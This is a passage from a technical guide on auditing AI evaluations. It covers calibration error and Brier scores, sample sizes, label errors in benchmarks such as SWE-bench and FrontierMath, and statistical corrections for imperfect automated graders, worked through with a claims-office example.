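Afrin and Shihab make the Brier score one of their main measures and ECE a secondary one, partly so that an assistant that always states the same confidence does not look strong. This protection seems only partial, since the constant assistant in the example had the better Brier score until the auditor adjusted the other one. An office that wants to use confidence for sorting should also ask for AUROC, or for the share of errors it would catch by checking the least confident fifth of answers.

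### When chance looks like miscalibration

Another weakness of ECE is that even a perfectly calibrated system will appear to have some calibration error in a finite sample. Suppose the auditor divides 1,000 answers into ten groups of 100, and the true accuracy in each group is close to 90% and matches the stated confidence. The observed accuracy in a group has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard error, so the observed accuracy in each group will be too high or too low by about 2.4 points on average. Because ECE ignores the direction of these errors, they do not cancel, and the auditor will find an average ECE of about 2.4 points when the true value is zero.

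The size of this bias depends on the number of groups and the number of answers. With twenty groups, the same 1,000 answers would show a bias of about 3.3 points. With ten groups, the bias would be about 7 points for 100 answers and about 0.8 for 10,000. An ECE of 3 points may therefore reflect real miscalibration in one study and only this bias in another.

Using fewer groups reduces the bias but can hide real errors. If the auditor merged all three rows of the table into one group, the assistant's ECE would fall from 6.5 points to 1.5, because the overconfident and underconfident answers would offset each other again.

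A simulation shows how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance. The auditor assumes every stated confidence is right, randomly marks each of the same 1,000 answers correct or incorrect with those probabilities, and calculates ECE with the same groups. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of values that a perfectly calibrated system would produce. A measured ECE inside that range is little evidence of miscalibration. The Brier score does not have this bias because it is a plain average over answers, and it has an ordinary standard error.

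### How many cases a calibration estimate needs

In a preprint, Wang, an independent researcher, derives a limit on how precisely any method can estimate ECE from randomly drawn cases. The limit depends on L, the maximum rate at which miscalibration can change with confidence. If L is 1, the difference between confidence and accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points between answers at 80% confidence and answers at 90%.

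The reasoning follows from the choice of groups. With B groups of equal width, variation inside a group can hide miscalibration of up to about L/B. The chance error is about √(εB/m), where ε is the error rate and m is the number of checked cases. More groups reduce the hidden part and increase the chance part. The two are equal when B is (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and each is then

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

For the claims office, with L = 1, an error rate of 10% and 1,000 cases, this gives about 22 groups and an error of about 4.6 points in the calibration estimate. The standard error for accuracy from the same cases is about 0.95 points. Halving the error in the calibration estimate takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for accuracy, and reducing it to one point would take 100,000 cases.

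The 4.6 points are only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the proof leaves a constant factor open and there is a logarithmic gap between the limit and the best method Wang analyses. They also describe the worst case, in which miscalibration varies with confidence in the way that is hardest to estimate within the limit set by L. An auditor who can assume a simpler pattern needs far less data. *Temperature scaling*, for example, uses one number to move all the confidences either towards 50% or away from it. If one such number describes the miscalibration, Wang's formulas give an error of about one point for the claims office, roughly the same as for accuracy. But one number would not describe the miscalibration of the assistant in the table, whose 99% needs to be lowered and whose 60% needs to be raised.

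Wang also reports that auditors can reduce the error by using each answer's confidence to decide which answers to grade. In a trial on MMLU with 2,000 graded answers, this reduced the error to between 0.8 and 0.9 points for three models. The claims office could try something similar, since it would know every answer's confidence before grading. It would still have to grade some answers, because Wang proves that unlabelled outputs alone cannot establish calibration in the worst case.

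From the cube-root formula, Wang concludes that "better models are harder to audit". Whether that is true depends on the precision the auditor wants. The middle column below comes from Wang's own figures, and the last applies the same formula, m = Lε/δ³, where δ is the desired precision:

| Error rate | Cases for a precision of 1 point | Cases for a precision of half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
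| 10% | 100,000 | 800 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80,000 |

At a fixed precision, a more accurate model is easier to audit because the correctness of its answers varies less from case to case. It becomes harder to audit only if the auditor demands more precision as errors become rarer, which can be reasonable. A system that states 99% confidence and is right 98% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as its users expect, though its calibration is off by only one percentage point. Estimating a rare error rate to within half its value also takes more cases as errors become rarer, so the difficulty is not specific to calibration.

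The preprint has two other problems. First, Wang sometimes uses the calibration limit to dismiss differences in accuracy. On 1,534 MMLU questions about professional law, Llama 3.1 405B scored 72% and two other models scored 68%, and Wang classes the difference as noise because it is below a limit of 17.5 points. The ordinary standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of four. Second, in one run Llama 4 Maverick got all 701 questions wrong on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. Guessing would have got about half right, so a scoring fault is the more likely explanation. Neither problem affects the argument about groups, which an auditor can check by hand, but both weaken Wang's claims about published benchmarks.

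### Results for recent models

ConfidenceBench tests stated confidence with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Fifty are spatial puzzles, fifty are exact calculations, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty ask for facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

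The last column of these selected results is calculated from the accuracies. It gives the Brier score the same answers would have received if the model had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points | 0.103 | 0.143 |
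| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 points | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 6.7 points | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 points | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 points | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' confidences were very informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no better than a constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse, although it was among Google's newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score because Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, while Claude's confidences improved more on the constant. The mixture of questions probably makes all the better models look more reliable than they would elsewhere, because a model can easily tell a question nobody could answer, such as the colour of the kiosk, from a calculation. The claims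 office's questions are unlikely to divide so clearly.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. For the two leaders this rests on Brier scores that differ only after the third decimal place, and their ECEs differ by less than two points. A clearer case is Claude Opus 4.5, which had almost the same accuracy as GPT-5 with low reasoning effort (74.5% against 74.9%) but nearly twice the ECE (14.1 points against 7.8).

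With 200 questions in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score near 0.10 could show an ECE of 5 or 6 points by chance. The volunteer's 5.3 points are therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and the best models are not far above that level. The researchers' error bars don't include this chance variation, because they cover only the differences between runs on the same 200 questions. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the researchers scored each one as a random guess at 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions.

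Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration in AI agents by asking them to rate their confidence after finishing each task. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates an agent's successes from its failures, had generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. On GAIA's research tasks, it had not improved noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models. From τ-bench, the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

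An agent's calibration can improve because it gets more tasks right, even if it judges its own work no better than before. If an agent always reports about 99% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is roughly its error rate, so it falls as accuracy rises. Wang's data show this pattern in Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model whose token probabilities were above 99% on 86% of the MMLU questions. Its ECE was 14.3 points on MMLU, where its error rate was 16.5%, and 3.8 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where its error rate was 3.9%. Higher accuracy may also account for some of the agents' better calibration, which would help explain why their confidence on GAIA moved closer to their accuracy on average but was no better at identifying failures.

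## Checking the answer key

The calculations so far assume that every mark is correct. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, a system that never errs will appear to have an error rate of about 3%. As systems improve, mistakes in the key make up a growing share of their recorded errors. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the key is wrong, and whether its mistakes make the system look worse or better than it is.

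### How to audit a set of labels

The auditor checks a random sample of questions and, separately, the disputed ones, where the answer from the system, or from any of several systems, differs from the key. The random sample gives an estimate of how often the key is wrong. If the key is wrong on 10 of 200 randomly chosen questions, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate on the whole set is 2.7% to 9.0%. Checking disputed questions usually finds more errors for the same work, but their error rate does not apply to the rest of the set, so the auditor has to keep the two counts separate.

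People who know the subject then answer each question without seeing the old label or the system's answer, since either could sway them. At least two people should work separately and record their answers before comparing them. Shuffling the disputed questions in with the random ones also helps, because reviewers may otherwise guess that everything they receive is suspect.

When the reviewers' answer differs from the key, the auditor has to find out why. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from samples of fifteen older benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, you have 14 bags of cookies and are asked how many bags you have, but the key gives the answer as 2. The auditor can correct the key and keep the question. Another problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty, so no answer is right and the auditor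 has to remove the question.

In the fourteen text benchmarks, which supplied 3,062 questions, Vendrow and colleagues corrected the key for 26 and removed 310 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly posed. An auditor who looked only for wrong keys would have missed most of these problems. However, the cleaned benchmark measures performance only on clear questions. The claims staff will still ask unclear ones, so the office should keep the unclear questions in a separate set and report results on them separately.

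When a program does the grading, its tests may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, in which a model has to fix a bug and pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A working fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests check for three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the description covers only one.

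Cleaning a benchmark can also expose real model errors. In early 2025, Vendrow and colleagues tested models on cleaned versions of older benchmarks, and on most of them no model got everything right. When asked what "it" refers to in a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" is full of ink, several models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Developers had largely stopped using the older benchmarks because they blamed the last few errors on bad labels.

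### Label errors and rankings

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known study of wrong labels, examined ten widely used sets of images, text and audio. The researchers used a trained classifier to flag items for which it confidently predicted a different label. They then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each and counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors they checked. The ten sets had an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches.

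These figures are minimums because the crowd workers reviewed only flagged items. For ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review about 1,000 images that the classifier had not flagged. The experts judged 16% of them mislabelled. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so including their errors raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

Many of these extra errors are debatable. The experts thought that the existing label and the classifier's alternative both applied in 9.1% of the unflagged images, and that the alternative was better in only 3.2%. When the flagged and unflagged images are weighted by their shares of the set, about 5% of ImageNet had a wrong label with one clear replacement. The error rate is therefore 5% or 20% depending largely on how the auditor counts photographs that show two things.

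Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, as one would expect if bad labels lower every model's score by about the same amount. But the ranking changed greatly on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, came first on the original labels for these images and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the images with corrected labels rose from 2.9% of the test set to about 9%.

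The way these images were chosen may exaggerate the reversal. The ResNet-50 classifier flagged the ImageNet labels and proposed the replacements, so models that err in similar ways may have had an advantage. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to 2nd.

### What an audit of failures can show

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, they checked for functions the description did not mention, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

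The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that the engineers reviewed. They found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, and did not review the other 362. The flawed share of the whole benchmark could therefore be anything from 16.4%, if all the unreviewed tasks are sound, to 88.8%, if none are. The upper figure is implausible because three experts screened every task before the benchmark's release in 2024, but that screening missed the flaws in these 82 tasks.

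Even the lower figure matters when scores are high. If no model could pass the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. In practice, a model can pass some of them, for instance if it saw the original repair during training.

An audit that rechecks only the answers marked wrong can raise the system's score but not lower it, because reviewers either confirm each error or find that the answer was right. The audit misses wrong answers that were marked right, which are likely when the system and the key rely on the same faulty source.

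Suppose the claims office's answer key and its assistant both rely partly on last year's policy terms. Senior adjusters recheck the 100 answers marked wrong and find that 40 are correct under this year's terms, which lowers the estimated error rate from 10% to 6%. They then recheck a random 90 of the 900 answers marked right and find that 4 are wrong. That suggests about 40 errors among the 900, so the estimated error rate is (60 + 40) / 1,000, or 10% again. The key's two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out, so rechecking only the answers marked wrong would have made the estimate less accurate.

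The sample of passes is also the main source of uncertainty. The Wilson interval for 4 errors in 90 is 1.7% to 10.9%, so the overall error rate could be from about 8% to 16%. Once the adjusters have checked all the failures, they should use their remaining time to check more passes.

Vendrow and colleagues reduced this blind spot by inspecting every question on which at least one of several models disagreed with the key. They could still miss a fault, but only if every model agreed with the key, so they call their count of faults a lower bound.

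In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026), an independent researcher, gives a small example of a system and a grader that shared a mistake. Yuan tested whether small language models obeyed explicit requests, such as a length limit, with and without software that made them repair failed answers. The automatic checker and the repair software both wrongly counted punctuation towards length. Correcting the checker raised one model's passes without repair from 186 to 209 out of 329 and lowered its passes with repair from 267 to 263, so the apparent benefit of the repair software fell from 81 answers to 54. It rose to 75 once Yuan corrected the repair software too.

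### Faults in passed tasks

When OpenAI published the first audit, it recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In this process, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming a judgment before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

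OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, assuming that the 445 tasks that passed the filter are sound. Neither group reviewed those tasks. Reviewing a random sample of them would have shown how much the filter missed.

Unlike the audit of failures, this one also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Weak tests may be harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong, so the reviewer has to think of a bad repair that the tests would accept.

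The published scores show that models pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 56. An evaluator therefore cannot correct the score by assuming the model failed every broken task. It is better to remove the broken tasks and rescore the model on the rest.

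### When reviewers miss the errors

A random sample gives an accurate error rate only if the reviewers can recognise errors. The history of FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days, shows how far off the estimate can be when they cannot. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians, and other experts reviewed each problem. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in twenty. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) used 10% as a cautious figure for the error rate.

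In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

The benchmark grew between the two counts, so they do not cover exactly the same problems. Still, the most likely explanation for the bulk of the difference is that the earlier reviewers missed errors. If the true rate was already near 42% in 2024, they caught only about one in eight errors. A larger random sample would not have corrected this bias.

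The low estimate also affected conclusions about the models. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 165 of 290 problems had been solved at least once by some model. It guessed that repeated attempts might bring this to 70%, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that the models probably couldn't solve the remaining 20% or so. The later update corrected or removed 128 problems in the same part of the benchmark, about as many as the 125 that no model had solved. These may not be the same problems, but faulty problems could account for far more of the unsolved ones than Epoch AI allowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores were higher after the update and the rankings were similar.

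An auditor can test the reviewers much as Lavinda tests AI evaluators, by planting errors among the other questions and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch half, the key probably contains about twice as many natural errors as they report. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

AI reviewers can help, but the recent audits don't show that they are generally better than people. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath uncovered many errors that the mathematicians had missed, but on SWE-bench Pro the engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the system under test, so people should check a sample of the labels it accepts.

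### When competent people disagree

Sometimes the reviewers follow the procedure and still disagree. The ImageNet experts initially agreed on only 77% of the images, then discussed the others until they reached a consensus. The usual alternative is a majority vote. Either method leaves a single label, which doesn't show how much the reviewers disagreed.

The way an answer key handles disagreement among experts can also reverse a finding about calibration. Suppose the claims office has 100 questions, and on each, six of its ten senior adjusters would endorse the assistant's ruling and four would not. The assistant states 90% confidence each time. If the majority vote determines the correct answer, the assistant is right on all 100 and looks underconfident by 10 points. But an adjuster chosen at random would endorse only 60% of the rulings, and measured against that rate the assistant is overconfident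 by 30 points.

The auditor can avoid this by keeping the spread of answers as the label, which here is 0.6 rather than 1. The choice of label also changes which confidence earns the better (lower) Brier score:

| Stated confidence | Brier score against the majority | Brier score against the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The majority label rewards the assistant for ignoring a real disagreement.

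Measuring the spread on each question takes many labellers, but testing calibration does not. If q is the share of all adjusters who would endorse a ruling, c is the stated confidence, and k randomly chosen adjusters label the question, the expected squared difference between c and the share who endorse it is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)/k

The second term is noise from using a small panel. As with the ordinary Brier score, it does not affect which confidence scores best, so an office with a limited budget could send each answer to one randomly chosen adjuster. Over many answers, this would test calibration against the spread. It would not show which questions are contested, so the office would still need several labels for some questions.

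Whether the spread is the right label depends on why people disagree. If four adjusters have overlooked a clause that settles the question, the 60% reflects their mistakes, and the auditor should show them the clause and ask again. If all the adjusters have read the same clause and still disagree about what it means, the spread describes expert opinion better than a vote does.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on photographs with about 51 human labels each and on pairs of sentences with 100 judgments each of how one sentence bears on the truth of the other. Dogah used temperature scaling to adjust the confidence of several small models, fitting it once to single labels and once to the spread of human labels, and scored both versions against that spread. Fitting to single labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine comparisons. The difference was 0.002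 to 0.003 for photographs, where people mostly agree, and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs.

The results for sentences probably overstate the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the two versions on different sets of items, and the version fitted to the spread used items from the same collection as the final test. In five of the six sentence comparisons, that version also had the lower calibration error against majority labels, which would be surprising if the kind of label were the only difference. On half of the sentence data, the models chose the right one of three possible answers only 50% to 53% of the time. The photograph results don't show the same problem, but the choice of label made little difference there.

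## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

Even with a sound answer key, the claims office's audit depends on an automated grader that can misread an answer. Instead of marking all 1,000 answers themselves, which would make the grader unnecessary, the senior adjusters can mark a smaller gold sample, measure how often the grader errs on it, and use those error rates to correct the reported 10%. The calculation is simple, but it works only if the grader errs at the same rates outside the gold sample. Two recent papers disagree about how safe that assumption is.

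### From the grader's marks to the true error rate

Suppose the adjusters find that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.98 (the share of right rulings it marks correct) and a specificity of 0.60 (the share of wrong rulings it marks wrong). It then rejects only 2% of right rulings but passes 40% of wrong ones.

If θ is the assistant's true accuracy, the answers that the grader marks correct are the right ones it recognises plus the wrong ones it lets through:

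share marked correct = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

share marked correct = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as *Youden's J*. A perfect grader has a J of 1. If a grader passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, J is 0 and its marks carry no information. For any other grader, the auditor can solve for the accuracy:

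true accuracy = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the claims office, J is 0.58 and the grader marked 90% of the answers correct, so the true accuracy is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.58, or 86.2%, which makes the error rate 13.8% rather than the 10% implied by the grader's marks.

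| | Truly right | Truly wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 845 | 55 | 900 |
| Marked wrong | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| All | 862 | 138 | 1,000 |

The grader missed 55 errors and reported 17 that were not errors. The correction recovers these totals, but the office can't use it to identify which 55 of the 900 passed answers are wrong.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the grader had marked 99% of the answers correct, the corrected accuracy would be 101.7%. Chance can produce a small excess like this, but a large one means the grader's error rates on these answers differ from those in the gold sample.

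### When the raw score flatters

The claims grader flatters the assistant because it is lenient, but the same grader would make a better assistant look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw score changes from too high to too low at an accuracy of

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For the claims grader, this is 0.40 / 0.42, or 95.2%.

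| True error rate | Share the grader marks wrong |
|---|---|
| 40% | 25.2% |
| 20% | 13.6% |
| 13.8% | 10.0% |
| 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

When the assistant makes many mistakes, the grader accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. But because the grader rejects 2% of right answers, most of the errors it reports are false alarms when the assistant makes almost no mistakes.

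The grader's mistakes also make differences in error rate look smaller. If a new version of the assistant cut the true error rate from 20% to 10%, the share marked wrong would fall from 13.6% to 7.8%, so a ten-point improvement would look like about six points.

### The margin of error after correction

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because the adjusters estimated the grader's error rates from a sample too. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

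[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the share of n answers that the grader marks correct, q₁ is the grader's sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity. The gold sample contains m₁ truly correct answers and m₀ truly wrong ones. The three terms are the uncertainty in the grader's score, in its specificity and in its sensitivity.

With 100 gold cases of each kind, separate from the 1,000 audited answers, the 95% interval for the office's error rate is 8.1% to 19.5%. The raw interval, 8.3% to 12.0%, ends below the corrected estimate of 13.8%. For small gold samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval that adds one success and one failure to each gold count, which here gives 6.4% to 19.1%.

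Having the grader mark more answers would not help much. Marking an unlimited number would eliminate the first term but shrink the margin only from 5.7 points to 4.7. A poor grader widens the margin greatly because the terms in the brackets are divided by J². If J were 0.29 instead of 0.58 and those terms stayed the same, the margin would double.

Just over half of the variance comes from the sensitivity, even though the grader is wrong about only 2% of right answers. Most of the assistant's answers are right, so a small error in the estimated sensitivity affects many of them. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest piloting with perhaps ten gold cases of each kind, then choosing a split that suits the grader's apparent error rates. For the claims office, their rule would put about 133 of the 200 gold cases on right answers and 67 on wrong ones, which would lower the margin only slightly, to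 5.5 points.

Finding the wrong answers is the more practical difficulty. At an error rate of 13.8%, the adjusters would have to mark about 725 randomly chosen answers to find 100 wrong ones. Choosing them from the answers that the grader marked wrong would be quicker, but the sample would then include only errors that the grader caught, so the grader's specificity would appear to be 100% whatever its true value.

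### Testing a claim against a limit

An office may only need to know whether the error rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into one on the error rate measured by the grader, instead of correcting the score. They count a failure as a positive, so their "true positive rate" is what this report calls specificity.

Suppose the office wants to claim an error rate below 20%, with at most a 5% chance of making the claim when it is false. If the true rate were 20%, the claims grader would mark 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.20, or 13.6%, of the answers as wrong. The test subtracts an allowance for chance error in both the audit and the estimates of the grader's error rates. With 100 gold cases of each kind, the allowance is 3.0 points, so the office can make the claim if the grader marks fewer than 10.6% of the answers as wrong. It marked 10%, just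 under the threshold. For the office to claim an error rate below 15%, the grader would have to mark fewer than 7.9% as wrong.

If the office knew the grader's error rates exactly, the threshold for the 20% claim would rise from 10.6% to 11.8%, and an assistant that truly met the limit would pass more often. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "Oracle Gap" and find it substantial for every practical method they tested. Tests based on prediction-powered inference, described next, were better than the researchers' own test at recognising systems that met the limit. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker test because it reports the grader's two error rates, which help an evaluator decide whether to replace the grader.

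### Using the gold sample twice

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the gold sample only to measure the grader. If the sample is a random selection of the assistant's answers, it also gives a direct estimate of the assistant's accuracy. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from that estimate and uses the grader to refine it. The improved version, PPI++, is

accuracy = gold accuracy + w × (grader's score on the full sample − grader's score on the gold sample)

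Suppose the adjusters mark a random 200 of the 1,000 answers and find 176 (88%) right. The grader marked 183 of these 200 (91.5%) correct, compared with 90% of all 1,000. The gold sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so the 88% estimate should come down.

The weight w sets the size of the correction, and its best value is the difference in true accuracy between answers the grader passes and answers it rejects. In the gold sample, 173 of the 183 passed answers were right (94.5%), and 3 of the 17 rejected answers were right (17.6%), so w is 0.77. The estimate is 88% − 0.77 × 1.5 points, or about 86.8%, an error rate of 13.2%. The office would get the same figure by applying these two accuracies to the 900 passed and 100 rejected answers.

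If the grader were useless, the two accuracies would be equal and w would be zero, leaving the gold accuracy unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen correction, by contrast, divides by J, so it becomes very unstable as J approaches zero.

The margins below are for 200 random gold cases among the 1,000, with a true accuracy of 86.2% and the sensitivity and specificity given earlier.

| Method | 95% margin | What the gold sample must share with the target population | For a new version of the assistant |
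|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sample alone | ±4.8 points | The assistant's accuracy | New gold labels |
| Rogan–Gladen, applied to the other 800 answers | ±6.4 points | The grader's sensitivity and specificity | Old labels, if the grader's error rates have not changed |
| PPI, with a weight of 1 on the other 800 answers | ±4.2 points | The assistant's accuracy and the grader's average bias | New gold labels |
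| PPI++ | ±3.8 points | The assistant's accuracy and the grader's error rates | New gold labels |

An office that used its 200 gold labels only for the Rogan–Gladen correction would do worse than one that ignored the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat the gold sample alone, and then only for systems with an accuracy near 50%. For a system with 90% accuracy, the grader has to be right about 93% of the time. They tested seven model graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini already met the condition.

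*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order in the table holds generally. In large samples with randomly chosen gold cases, PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. For right-or-wrong marks, no other standard method can be more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions. In the paper's simulations with a grader that was right 60% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

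### How many gold labels a grader can save

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena, using human votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models. They treated a random tenth of the votes as gold and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the rest. The uncorrected 90% intervals almost always contained the true win rate for some combinations of model and grader, and never did for others. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

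They do not report results from the gold votes alone. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 gold votes, but a textbook 90% interval from that many votes is at most 26 points wide. The graders therefore seem to have saved no human labels, which isn't surprising given that their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

Even a good grader can save only a limited number of gold labels. With unlimited grader marks, PPI++ improves precision as much as multiplying the number of gold labels by 1 / (1 − r²) would, where r is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true labels. For the claims grader, r² is 0.44, so 200 gold labels would give the precision of at most 360. With the 1,000 answers that the office has, they give the precision of about 310.

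Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction method can help more than doubling the number of gold labels would. In the simple case where the grader recognises right and wrong answers equally well and is exactly as accurate as the system, the formula above gives a multiplier of 1 + (2θ − 1)². That is 1.25 for a system with 75% accuracy and 1.64 at 90%, and it approaches 2 only as the system approaches perfection. The limit matters most for the newest models, since any available grader may be weaker than they are. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller than the limit allows.

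*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested PPI and a related method, DSL, on four collections of short texts. On average, both brought the results of a later statistical analysis closer to a reference than a small number of expert labels did alone. DSL did better overall but less consistently. The study treated the expert labels as true, but they can be wrong too, as its limitations section acknowledges. With a random gold sample, all these methods estimate how often the experts would approve an answer. If the adjusters overlook one in ten wrong rulings, the office's estimate will settle around 12.4% instead of 13.8%.

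### Reusing the gold sample

A gold sample would be much cheaper if the office could reuse it next month or for the next version of the assistant. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then have an advantage that the margins do not show.

Suppose the adjusters drew their 200 gold cases from a month of unusually hard questions, when the assistant was right only 70% of the time. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same as now, it would have marked about 80.6% of those answers correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not use the assistant's accuracy on the gold sample, so it still gives 86.2% for the present month. PPI++ starts from that 70% and adds a weighted share of the difference between the 90% the grader marks correct now and the 80.6% it marked correct in the gold sample. The best weight for a separate gold sample of this size is about 0.65, which adds only 6.1 points,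 so the estimated error rate would be about 24%, far above the true 13.8%.

Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation where the system's accuracy was 50% in the test but varied from 25% to 75% in the gold sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed close to the true value, while those from PPI and from the gold sample alone did not. Epidemiologists and others who use a classifier to estimate how common something is rely on the same condition. For example, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) assume in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* that the proportion of positives may differ between the two samples, but that the classifier's scores for truly positive cases have the same distribution in both, as do its scores for truly negative cases.

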